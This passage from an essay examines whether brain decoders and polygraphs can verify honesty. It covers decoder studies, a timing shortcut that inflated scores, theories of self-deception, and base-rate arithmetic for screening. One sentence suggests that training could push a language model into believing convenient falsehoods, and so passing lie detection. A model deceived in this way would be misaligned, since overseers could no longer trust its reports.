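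Much recent work starts from a decoder for fMRI scans described in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023). The researchers scanned three people for about 16 hours each while they listened to stories. fMRI measures blood flow, which changes over several seconds, so each scan reflects many words and can't be decoded one word at a time. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict the brain response to a piece of text. When they decoded a new scan, a language model generated possible next words, the program predicted the response to each, and the decoder kept the candidates whose predicted responses best fitted the scan.

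The decoder recovered the gist of stories people heard or imagined telling, and even of silent films they watched. Because it paraphrases, counting wrong words is a harsh way to score it. It depended on the subject's cooperation. When two speakers talked at once, it reconstructed the speech the listener was attending to, and people could disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. A decoder trained on other people's scans did substantially worse.

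That last protection may not hold. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Huth and Tang (2025) worked on transferring a decoder to a new person after training it on many hours of data from other people. They had the new person and the others take in the same stories or films, then aligned their brain responses. They hope to help patients who cannot speak and who may also struggle to understand hours of recorded stories. The same technique would shorten the training for a reluctant minister, although she would still have to lie in the scanner and pay attention.

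Meta's Brain2Qwerty uses faster signals. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 35 volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them without seeing the result. Some were recorded with EEG, some with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and a few with both. The decoder made about twice as many errors with EEG as with MEG. It tended to confuse letters that sit close together on the keyboard, which suggests that it relied mainly on signals for moving the fingers. A person who thinks without typing would not produce those signals.

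A language model corrects the decoder's output, so the result may not be a verbatim record of what a person produced. When a volunteer who was supposed to type *el beneficio supera los riesgos* ("the benefit outweighs the risks") typed *ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis*, the decoder returned the correct sentence. This is very helpful to a patient, but in an interrogation it could replace the subject's words with something more plausible.

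In June 2026 Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) announced a second version, again tested on people who were typing. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data and reached 78% of words for the best of the nine participants.

### A decoder that scored well without a brain

A high score does not prove that a decoder uses brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) re-examined an influential MEG method from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. In that method, researchers tell the program when each word began and give it the three seconds of recording that follow, and the program processes all the words of a sentence together. Since most words last far less than three seconds, neighbouring recordings overlap, and the amount of overlap reveals how long each word was.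 "The" is short, so a program can make a good guess at it from timing alone.

Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal that was unrelated to the words but overlapped in the same way. The program scored 22.0% when choosing among the fifty most frequent words, compared with 22.3% with real brain data. When it had to decode each real recording separately, its score dropped to 9.5%. The researchers reproduced the effect in 32 more people. The hotel reviews used to test lie detectors allow a similar shortcut.

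The leak arises only when the program receives the start time of each word, and removing the leak made the decoder better at reconstructing whole sentences, so the finding doesn't discredit brain decoding in general. But a buyer who saw only the original score couldn't have told that most of the improvement came from the timing of the words.

### Inner speech

The best evidence that a machine can decode silent speech comes from electrodes inside the brain. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes four people whose speech was badly damaged by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. All four had electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When three of them imagined saying sentences, a decoder turned the sentences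 into text in real time.

The table compares the error rates. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence.

| Study | Recording | People and data | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lévy and colleagues | MEG | 20 people, about 5,000 sentences | Typing memorised sentences | 32% of characters |
| Meta | MEG | 9 people, 10 hours each | Typing sentences | 39% of words |
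| Jayalath and Parker Jones | MEG | 1 person, about 80 hours | Hearing words from a list of 92 | 66% of words, or 37% with five recordings of each word |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implanted electrodes | 3 people, up to 1 hour of inner speech plus earlier attempts to speak aloud | Imagining sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14% to 33% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implanted electrodes | 2 of the same people | Imagining sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26% to 54% of words |

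These tasks differ too much to rank, and people cooperated in all of them. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The researchers had set it to decode each number independently of the previous one, because a language model that predicts "four" after "three" could have produced a count by itself.

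Freer thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers told participants to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish these phrases because they could not tell whether they matched what the participants had been thinking.

They also tested two safeguards against decoding private thoughts by accident. A decoder built for people who try to speak aloud can be trained to ignore inner speech, because the motor cortex carries a separate signal of the intention to move. A decoder built for inner speech can stay locked until the user silently says a keyword, which the system detected with high accuracy. These protections are sensible for a patient who controls her own device, but an interrogator could leave them out.

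### Conduit's 10,000 hours

Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, wants to decode thoughts without surgery or typing, and thinks it can do so by collecting far more data. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reported the company's claim to have recorded roughly 10,000 hours from thousands of people in a basement studio, which Conduit believed was the largest collection of its kind. By comparison, *LibriBrain100* (2026) describes an open collection of 100 hours. New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete* reports that a rival start-up, Sabi, also claims the largest dataset, with some 100,000 hours from 100 volunteers.

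Sabi's figures imply about 1,000 hours per volunteer, while Conduit's imply five hours or fewer. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each person improved decoding more than adding people did. That study had only eight participants and used fMRI, so its finding may not apply to a dataset as broad as Conduit's.

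The fullest account of Conduit's progress comes from an employee. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that the similarity in meaning between the decoder's predictions and what people wrote rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. On such a line, going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours would bring the same gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000. She places the technology in its "GPT-2 era", a reference to OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote fluent but unreliable text. She gives no error rate and is openly vague about the hardware.

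No independent evaluation of Conduit's decoder is publicly known as of October 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot run the kind of control that exposed the timing shortcut, and they have to take the company's word that more data brings steady improvement.

Similarity in meaning is also a poor measure for checking honesty. LibriBrain100 includes the sentences "i am good" and "i am not good", which share a topic and differ by one word. A decoder that reliably got the topic right but sometimes lost the "not" could score well on similarity, yet be useless for telling whether the minister was thinking that she had an agreement or that she had none.

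### From a decoded sentence to a belief

Suppose a decoder makes no mistakes, and it prints "we signed it in March" while the minister denies the agreement. She is lying if she is remembering the signing, but the decoder could print the same words if she were recalling a newspaper's accusation, imagining what her opponents will say next, or wondering whether her deputy acted behind her back.

Existing decoders mix up some of these activities. In the inner-speech study, hearing a word or reading it silently produced a pattern much like that of saying it inwardly. For one participant, the researchers could identify with 92% accuracy which of seven words the person was hearing. They were less accurate when the person was trying to say a word aloud. If a committee member asks "Did you sign a secret agreement?", some of what the decoder picks up may come from hearing the question.

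The confusion can also help a liar. If a minister who has a secret agreement silently rehearses "I have no secret agreement", the decoder will output a sentence that matches her public statement. A committee that treated the match as proof of honesty would wrongly clear her.

Decoding pictures instead of words does not solve this problem. *Mind captioning* describes a method that uses fMRI scans to produce written descriptions of scenes that people are watching or recalling. A description of two ministers shaking hands over a document would not show whether the subject remembered the scene or had made it up.

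Much of what people believe never passes through their minds as a sentence. The minister believes that her office has a door, even if she never thinks about it during a hearing. A decoder that reports only her current thoughts would miss that belief, along with an agreement she had managed not to think about. Even when she has a relevant thought, the decoder may supply the wording. In Bashkansky's optimistic sketch of 2027, a user feels vaguely confused by a chart, and the system turns this into a polished request to relabel the legend. A decoder could similarly turn vague unease about an old dinner conversation into a confession.

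The decoder would need a further signal that separates a sentence a person accepts from one she is only entertaining. The idea is not absurd, since the motor cortex carries a signal that separates trying to speak from imagining speech. But none of these decoding studies established an equivalent for belief. To look for one, researchers would have to record people thinking sentences they believed and sentences they did not, and know independently which were which. That is easy for a sentence about the capital of France, but it is much harder to know whether a minister believes her own denial when she has good reasons to want it to be true.

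## Self-deception and the limits of reading a mind

A person who badly wants something to be true can end up believing it, and then there is no lie to detect. Suppose a man running for president says that he seeks power only to serve, and his main plan is to build rural clinics. When the last government offered him the health ministry, where he could have built them, he turned it down because the job would have kept him out of the race. When a rival with the same plan and a better chance of winning asked for his support, he decided that she lacked experience. Yet if an old friend asks him in private why he is running, he gives the same answer and believes it.

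A perfect detector of conscious lying clears him because he is honest, but he is wrong about himself. Voters who wanted to know whether he would put the clinics ahead of his career have learned only that he thinks he would. Whether they could learn more from a more powerful machine depends on what self-deception is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that philosophers dispute almost everything about it, including its definition.

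### One belief or two

In ordinary deception, the deceiver knows the truth and deliberately gets the victim to believe something else. If self-deception works the same way, the candidate is both deceiver and victim. He has to believe that he wants power for its own sake and also believe that he doesn't, which seems impossible if he is aware of both beliefs. He also has to carry out a plan to fool himself without noticing it. A few philosophers conclude that nobody can deceive himself, but most instead reject some part of the comparison with deceiving others.

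Donald Davidson thought that a self-deceiver holds both beliefs, separated by a mental barrier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. The candidate can believe "I want power for its own sake" and also believe "I don't", as long as he never puts the two together. Davidson thought this required only a mind that is "not wholly integrated", not a second person inside the candidate's head. On his account, the unwelcome belief also gives the candidate his motive for persuading himself of the opposite.

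If Davidson is right, the candidate still holds the true belief, and a good enough machine could find it. The machine would have to detect beliefs that he is unaware of, which is harder than catching him in a lie he knows he is telling. It would also return two answers, since he believes both that he is running only to serve and that he is not. His statement agrees with one belief and conflicts with the other, so the usual definition of honesty can't settle whether the statement is honest unless somebody decides in advance which belief counts.

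Alfred Mele, another philosopher, thinks that there is usually no second belief to find. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive himself into a new belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. His wishes bias the way he treats the evidence.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, in the normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
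4. The evidence he has supports the opposite belief better.

The candidate can deceive himself through ordinary bias, without ever having known the truth or intended to fool himself. He rereads the letters from grateful villagers and keeps putting off the ones asking why he refused the ministry. He takes the refusal as proof of how much the clinics matter to him, since only a president could protect them. When an adviser urges him to back his rival, he decides that the adviser doesn't understand politics. He commissions polls on whether voters trust him but not on whether she would win.

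Mele supports this picture with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described a milder hazard, the two groups of women no longer differed. The threat apparently made the women who consumed a lot of caffeine read more sceptically or less carefully. This would explain their doubts without assuming that they first believed the article and then persuaded themselves it was wrong.

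On Mele's account, a machine that could read all the candidate's beliefs, conscious or unconscious, might find only one about his motive, that he is running to serve. He would still love power, but he has never formed a belief about that desire. To discover it, the machine would have to read his desires and work out how they direct his attention, which is far more ambitious than lie detection. A biographer who knew about the ministry and the rival might do better without a machine.

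On Mele's account, a verifier could still detect the self-deceiver's doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a condition he later added to clarify his view is that the self-deceiver consciously believes there is a significant chance he is wrong. The candidate might be 70% sure of his motives while speaking as if he were certain, and a machine that measured confidence could expose the gap. But a scrupulous candidate who really is running to serve, and who has asked himself hard questions about it, might also be 70% sure, so the machine would give the best score to the candidate who had reflected least.

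Other philosophers doubt that "belief" is the right word for the candidate's state. They call it hope, pretence or imagination, or something in between believing and not believing. If one of them is right, there is no definite answer to whether he believes it, even if a machine prints "he believes it" or "he does not".

A forgetful person can also deceive himself on purpose, if he has enough time. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows the entry is false and counts on having forgotten this when he rereads it. Similarly, the candidate could write in January that he entered the race reluctantly, for the sake of the clinics, and by October he might believe it. A lie detector would then catch him in January but not in October. Mele admits that such cases are remote from everyday self-deception, but they give a committee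 some reason not to announce a test date a year ahead.

### Experiments that looked for the second belief

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, tried to show that people hold two contradictory beliefs, one of them outside awareness. They played recordings of voices, some of them the listener's own, asked people to identify the speaker, and measured skin conductance, which changes when people hear their own voice. Some listeners said that their own voice belonged to somebody else while their skin responded as if they had recognised it. To test whether these mistakes were motivated, the researchers compared people who had just experienced failure with people who had just experienced success. The failure group misidentified their own voices more often, while the success group misidentified other people's more often.

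If this were proof of a hidden belief, anyone building a mind-reading verifier could look for a candidate's hidden beliefs in much the same way. Mele objects that the skin may react to a familiar voice before the person has formed any belief about whose voice it is. He also cites the psychologists Douglas and Gibbins, who got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. Gur and Sackeim accused them of a logical error, but in *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985) they maintained that the original data could be explained without self-deception. The objection seems right. A skin response is evidence that something in the listener's brain registered the voice, but that can happen without the listener believing "that's me". A polygraph examiner who saw the same response beside a denial might well have called the denial a lie, although the listener was sincerely mistaken.

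In the best-known experiment on self-deception, Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water, then exercise, then do it again. According to Stanford University News Service, the students thought the study was about how the heart responds to rapid changes in temperature. Before the second immersion, some students learned that people who live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others learned that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they had been told indicated a long life, although how long they kept an arm in the water could not change the condition of their hearts.

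The researchers then asked the students whether they had shifted on purpose. PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 denied it and nine admitted it. About 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthier type of heart, compared with about a fifth of those who admitted trying. Most of the deniers therefore believed good news that they had produced themselves.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had shifted on purpose. Mele accepts that the students tried to shift and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the extra belief. A student who wants to be healthy and thinks a longer immersion would be a good sign has enough motive to keep her arm in the water, and she can act on it without believing, at any level, that she is doing so. The experiment didn't measure the extra belief,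 so Mele has the stronger case. It also couldn't rule out that some of the 29 were lying to the experimenters, which a working lie detector could have checked.

Later researchers have looked for an account of self-deception between holding one belief and holding two. *Effort denial in self-deception* proposes that people divide their belief between two explanations of their behavior, that they chose it and that it just happened to them, and adjust the split to suit themselves. In one of its experiments, women changed how much pain they tolerated when the change indicated good skin in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction.

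*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) used four experiments with a dot-tracking task to test the hypothesis that people deceive themselves more easily when the situation is vague. If the title is correct, whoever questions the candidate can make self-deception harder by asking something specific. "To serve" is vague enough to cover almost any ambition. "Would you withdraw tomorrow if your rival promised to build the clinics?" gives him much less room, and his hesitation would be informative even to a listener without a machine.

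PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a newer study of sweat. Skin conductance was highest when participants were deceiving someone, lowest when they were telling the truth, and in between when they were uncertain how well they had performed. The researchers believe that traces of deception survive on an unconscious level. But people who know they are unsure may also sweat a little, so the result fits conscious doubt equally well. Our candidate would probably get a middling score, which most examiners would call inconclusive.

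### Why better lie detection may reward self-deception

The biologist Robert Trivers thinks self-deception exists because of lie detection. Liars gain by fooling others, so people who can spot lies have an advantage. Conscious liars give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice. Someone who doesn't know he is deceiving anybody shows none of these signs, so natural selection favours people who hide the truth from themselves first.

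Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, develop the argument and add other advantages. Self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping a false story straight, and others who discover the falsehood may punish it less severely. People who overrate themselves also show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social rewards well beyond any one lie. To explain how the same person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers point to separations in the mind that psychologists already recognise, such as between conscious and unconscious memories.

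Like a suspicious neighbour, the polygraph and the brain scanner are meant to detect fear and effort, so they too miss a person who has deceived himself. A society that relies on such machines therefore gives people a new reason to deceive themselves.

Suppose 20 people want to be president. Ten would govern in order to serve. The other ten want power for its own sake, but only five of them know it. In the first election, a perfect detector of conscious lying removes those five, which cuts the share of power-seekers from a half to a third. But party leaders soon learn to recruit people who believe their own speeches, and ambitious people learn not to look too closely at their motives. If self-deceivers eventually fill the five empty places, the share of power-seekers returns to a half, and all of them have passed the test. A few elections would be enough for this to happen, without any biological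 evolution. Training could push a language model into believing convenient falsehoods in much the same way.

A machine that reads unconscious beliefs would only partly solve the problem. Trivers accepts Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception, in which the self-deceiver still holds the true belief unconsciously. Mele replies that an unconscious belief might produce telltale signs, as it supposedly did in the voice experiments, so a person who lacks the true belief would be a better deceiver. By the same reasoning, the machine would screen out candidates with the divided minds that Davidson described but pass those whose bias had kept them from ever forming the true belief.

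Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so self-deception cannot make anyone a better liar. This is partly a dispute about words, since a false story can mislead voters whether or not the candidate believes it. His stronger objection is that von Hippel and Trivers's theory requires people to be good at detecting lies, but unaided listeners do barely better than chance. If our ancestors were no better, self-deception offered liars little because they already had little to fear from listeners. This weakens the evolutionary argument but not the worry about machines, because an accurate machine would create the pressure to self-deceive that human listeners never did.

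McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011) object that the theory ignores how unpleasant people find it to deceive others. They suggest that much self-deceptive talk is self-signalling, in which people say things partly to reassure themselves about what they are like. This would explain why the candidate repeats his line about service so often, like a ritual, and why self-deceivers often seem not to quite believe what they say. If they don't quite believe it, some of them would fail a good enough test.

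The most direct experimental support for Trivers comes from Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele's *Deception and self-deception* (2019), which describes two experiments with 688 participants in all. Participants first did a demanding mental task. Half of them then learned they could earn money by convincing others face to face that they had done well. When the researchers privately asked participants how well they thought they had done, this half was more overconfident than the other. The researchers also gave participants imprecise feedback, which raised some people's confidence by luck, and those people were more persuasive in the meetings that followed.

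This is better evidence than the cold-water study because the researchers randomly assigned who had a reason to be overconfident and who received encouraging feedback. But they found a change in one belief, which doesn't require an accurate belief underneath it. If the candidate's confidence in his own motives grew the same way when he decided to run, there may be nothing left of his earlier opinion for a machine to recover.

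Other studies are harder to interpret. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* compared the grades students predicted for themselves and their peers with the grades a tutor gave. Students who overrated themselves also tended to overrate their peers (a correlation of 0.30), which could mean that self-deceivers are easier to fool. When students predicted ranks instead of grades, the correlation fell to 0.07. Perhaps some students just predict high grades for everyone, which they cannot do with ranks.

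*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports that people who had to hide words from someone of high status later recalled fewer of those words than people who hid them from someone of low status. The two groups recalled other words equally well, so general nervousness is an unlikely explanation. If the effect is real forgetting, it could help a deceiver under questioning. If the memory were completely gone, a test for recognition of the hidden fact would also fail.

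### Not knowing one's own reasons

The candidate could be wrong about why he is running even if he had no wish to flatter himself. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, while feeling that they are reporting what they observed in themselves.

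The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* adds that people trust their own introspection even when they distrust everyone else's. In experiments, people given detailed reports of others' introspection still rated those reports as unreliable and their own as reliable. The article also warns that the evidence may be too limited to settle how reliable introspection is in normal circumstances. People choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to report, whereas someone who has spent two years deciding whether to run for president may know a good deal about the reasons for that decision.

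A verifier can check the answer to "Did you meet the mining company's director in May?" more reliably than the answer to "Why did you meet him?" The candidate either remembers the meeting or doesn't, but his account of why he went may be a guess that feels like a memory, and a lie detector can only confirm that he believes the guess. "I seek power only to serve" answers a why question, and the word "only" makes it a bold claim because it rules out every other motive.

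### Promises

Voters care about the candidate's motives mainly because they want to know what he will do, so they could ask for a promise instead. Suppose he says, "I will serve one term and then step down", and a perfect machine confirms that he intends to. He has not lied, but the machine measured his intention before the election, and he will have to act on it four years later. Mele describes an intention as being settled on doing something, though "not necessarily irrevocably". The candidate can be completely settled in October and change his mind in office without having deceived anyone.

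Rewarding people for their intentions also creates a difficulty, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money is in your account the next morning, so you don't have to drink the toxin to be paid. But if you realize that you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend tonight to do so.

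The candidate is in a similar position if voters reward a verified intention to step down. The promise helps him only until he wins, so a candidate who sees this and expects to enjoy power might be unable to form the intention the machine tests for. A candidate who has persuaded himself that he will be glad to go home after four years can form it, so he passes a test that the more realistic candidate might fail.

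Now suppose a banking crisis hits in the fourth year. The clinics are half built, his likely successor has never managed a budget, and everyone he listens to tells him the country can't risk a change of president. He announces that he will run again and says he is doing it purely out of duty. If the committee brings the machine back, he passes again. Both verdicts are correct, because he meant to leave when he promised to and now believes he must stay, but he has still broken his promise. A constitutional limit of one term would have done more for the voters than either test, provided someone other than the president could enforce it.

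## What an accuracy figure does and does not show

Unlike the imaginary machine that cleared the president twice, real verifiers make mistakes. A vendor might call one "90% accurate". Here, that will mean it flags 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. An employer whose employee has just failed the test needs to know the probability that she is lying, which also depends on what share of the people tested were liars.

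### From the error rates to the person who failed

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two numbers. Write *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of people tested who are lying. There are two ways to fail. A person can lie and get caught, which has probability *b* × *s*, or she can be honest and set off the machine anyway, which has probability (1 − *b*) × *f*. The probability that someone who failed is lying is the first of these divided by their sum:

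P(lying, given a failed test) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 10,000 employees all deny passing on secrets, and 10 of them are lying. The machine flags 9 of the 10 liars. It also flags 10% of the 9,990 honest employees, which is 999 people. Only 9 of the 1,008 people who failed are lying, or about 0.9%. Failing the test raises the probability that an employee is lying about ninefold, but from only 0.1%.

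Catching the tenth liar would hardly change this, because the machine would still flag 999 honest people. The employer needs a lower false positive rate. If it fell to 0.1%, the machine would flag 9 liars and about 10 honest people, and 47% of those flagged would be lying.

A pass is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. With the original machine, 8,992 people pass, and one of them is a liar. The employer can be 99.99% sure that someone who passed is honest, but could already be 99.9% sure before the test.

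The foreign minister who denies a secret agreement is a single case, not one of 10,000 employees, so the members of the parliamentary committee have to supply the base rate from their own judgement. Members who agree on the machine's accuracy can therefore still disagree about whether she lied. If she fails the test, a member who thought beforehand that she was equally likely to be lying or honest should now be 90% sure that she lied. A member who had put the chance of a lie at 5% should raise it only to 32%.

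### The screening table

The National Research Council made the same kind of calculation for the polygraph in its 2003 review. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in practice. The table shows who would fail at three settings.

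| Share of liars caught | Employees who fail | Employees judged correctly | Suspects who fail | Suspects judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 spies, 1,598 loyal | 84% | 4,000 guilty, 800 innocent | 82% |
| 50% | 5 spies, 340 loyal | 97% | 2,500 guilty, 170 innocent | 73% |
| 20% | 2 spies, 39 loyal | 99.5% | 1,000 guilty, 19 innocent | 60% |

In the first row, 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, but only 0.5% of the employees who fail are spies. Someone who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal investigations could easily expect too much of it in screening. With a less accurate test, even more loyal employees fail for every spy caught. The National Research Council calculated that the ratio would be about 450 to one at an index of 0.80.

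The percentages of correct judgements are misleading too. In the last row, the test judges 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Declaring everyone loyal without any test would be correct for 99.9% of employees. Balanced accuracy, which gives liars and honest people equal weight, is about 60% in that row.

### Who sets the threshold

The three rows describe one test with three thresholds for calling a chart deceptive. With a lower threshold, the test catches more liars but also wrongly flags more honest people, so only a better test can reduce both kinds of error. With an accuracy index of 0.80, the test catches 88% of liars and wrongly flags 50% of honest people at a threshold that the National Research Council calls "suspicious". At a "friendly" threshold, it catches 50% of liars and wrongly flags 12% of honest people.

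When the threshold is suspicious, most of the errors fall on loyal employees. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were effectively suspended, some for years. A friendly threshold lets more spies go undetected, which harms whoever those spies act against.

Several US security agencies seem to have erred towards passing people, even though they would be blamed for a missed spy, perhaps because they would otherwise have had to investigate so many employees. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for 15 years, the bureau tested 700 of its staff. Its director said in 2002 that less than 1% still had unresolved results. The National Research Council calculated that a polygraph that fails 1% of employees would catch only 13% of spies at an accuracy index of 0.80, and 30% at 0.90. The council worried that officials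 treated everyone who passed as "cleared", and it argued that elected officials or people they appoint should make such trade-offs. That seems right, because the choice is about who should suffer from the mistakes, and examiners have no special knowledge of that.

Interpreters can apply different standards even when they share an official threshold. In a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-point scale of how confident they were that the person was guilty. If all six had used the same point on the scale as the cutoff for calling someone deceptive, the most cautious would have accused 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

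### Taking the test again

An employer with 999 false accusations might retest everyone who failed. If each error were random and independent of the others, this would work well. About 100 honest employees would fail twice and about 10 would fail all three times, as would about 7 of the 10 liars. Someone who failed all three would then have a 42% chance of being a liar.

But an honest employee who fails because questions about espionage frighten her will probably be frightened next time as well. If 500 of the 999 are like her and fail every time, while the others fail only by chance, three rounds of testing leave about 501 honest people and 7 liars. Someone who failed all three then has a 1.4% chance of being a liar, hardly higher than after one test.

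Nobody knows how many false positives come from lasting traits of the person tested and so are likely to recur on a second test. Research reviewed by the National Research Council found that people differ in how strongly their bodies react, and that these differences are moderately stable over time. In 1980, Waid and Orne reported that innocent people whose skin conductance often jumped for no apparent reason were more likely to look guilty. A later government-sponsored study found no such connection, but its skin measurements barely detected lies, so it is weak evidence against the connection. Multiplying 10% by 10% to advertise a 1% error rate for two tests is therefore a guess, because it assumes that the errors are independent.

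Repeating a test can fail to catch liars for the same reason. If Hanssen had taken three tests, each with a 13% chance of catching him, and the outcomes had been independent, he would have had a 34% chance of failing at least one. If whatever got him through the first test also got him through the others, his chance of being caught would have stayed near 13%.

Asking several examiners to score one chart has a similar limitation. Their individual errors tend to cancel out, but if they all learned the same faulty scoring rule, they will agree on the wrong score.

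### Known lies and real lies

These calculations took the error rates as given. To measure those rates, researchers need to know which statements were lies. They know this in laboratory studies, but the lies there carry low stakes.

A study can also undercount a test's errors about honest people even when the researchers know exactly who lied. In three US Department of Defense studies of a polygraph test for spies, researchers told the mock spies to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. Honest participants who failed faced further questions, and when examiners found an innocent explanation for their reactions, the researchers removed some of them from the study. This made the false positive rate look lower than it was. Dropping inconclusive results also makes a test look more accurate, because an examiner who gives no verdict on the hard cases can do very well on the rest. In nine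 sets of results from Department of Defense screening studies, the share of examinations without a verdict ranged from none to half.

Studies of real investigations involve high stakes, but those that rely on confessions tend to leave out guilty people who passed the test. The National Research Council gives an example in which police test 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass, so the sensitivity is 67%. Police then get confessions from 30% of those who failed but only 10% of those who passed. Researchers who rely on these confessions include only 70 of the 300 suspects, 60 who failed and 10 who passed, and report a sensitivity of 86%.

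If confessing depends strongly enough on failing the test, an accuracy figure based on confessions does not measure how well the machine detects lies. An examiner could toss a coin for each suspect, call everyone who got tails a liar, and interrogate only them. Every guilty suspect who confessed would have got tails. A study based on those confessions would put the coin's sensitivity at 100%, although it catches half of all liars.

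A polygraph examiner's clean record proves little, because police tend to use the polygraph when other evidence is weak, so there is usually nothing that could reveal a mistake. The Center for Inquiry (2005) describes an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that in more than 20,000 tests he had "never been shown to have made a mistake".

Some confessions are also false. *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence* describes how interrogators told a father named Fox that he had failed a polygraph test about his daughter's death, and backed this up with fabricated results. Fox confessed although he was innocent, as many others have under such pressure. If an innocent suspect really fails and the examiner then talks him into confessing, a study that relies on confessions will count the polygraph's mistake as a success. Examiners may not notice, since Charles Honts and two colleagues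 reported in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019) that polygraph examiners could not tell true juvenile confessions from false ones.

Another problem for screening programmes is deciding what the test is supposed to find. Of the first 2,000 employees in a US Department of Energy programme, 85 showed reactions that led to more testing, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor security lapses. Some of the programme's representatives took this as evidence of high accuracy. But if the aim was to catch spies, these were 85 false alarms, unless somebody was hiding something worse. If the aim was to catch any lapse, the programme should also have counted the people who passed despite having committed one. The National Research Council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one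 lapse.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the polygraph answer the confession problem by arguing that guilty people who confess are no easier to detect than those who don't. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) uses cases from a large US government programme to compare guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects caught by other means. Similar results in the two groups would be evidence that confessors are not just the easy cases, but they wouldn't rule out the bias. Detectives may look harder at someone who has failed the test, so the suspects they catch through other evidence may also have failed more often than the guilty people they never catch.

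Laboratory studies, which don't depend on confessions, found about the same accuracy as field studies. The defenders could also cite this agreement, but it is weak evidence because both figures are probably too high, for different reasons.

Some defenders go further and claim that the polygraph is at least 90% accurate, and that the National Research Council's analysis supports them. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019), written by two critics of the technique, reviews the research published since 2003 and concludes that its quality had changed little and that the defenders had misrepresented the council's report. The critics are right about the 90% claim, because the council warned that its accuracy index was not a percentage of correct judgements.

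### What a validation study would need

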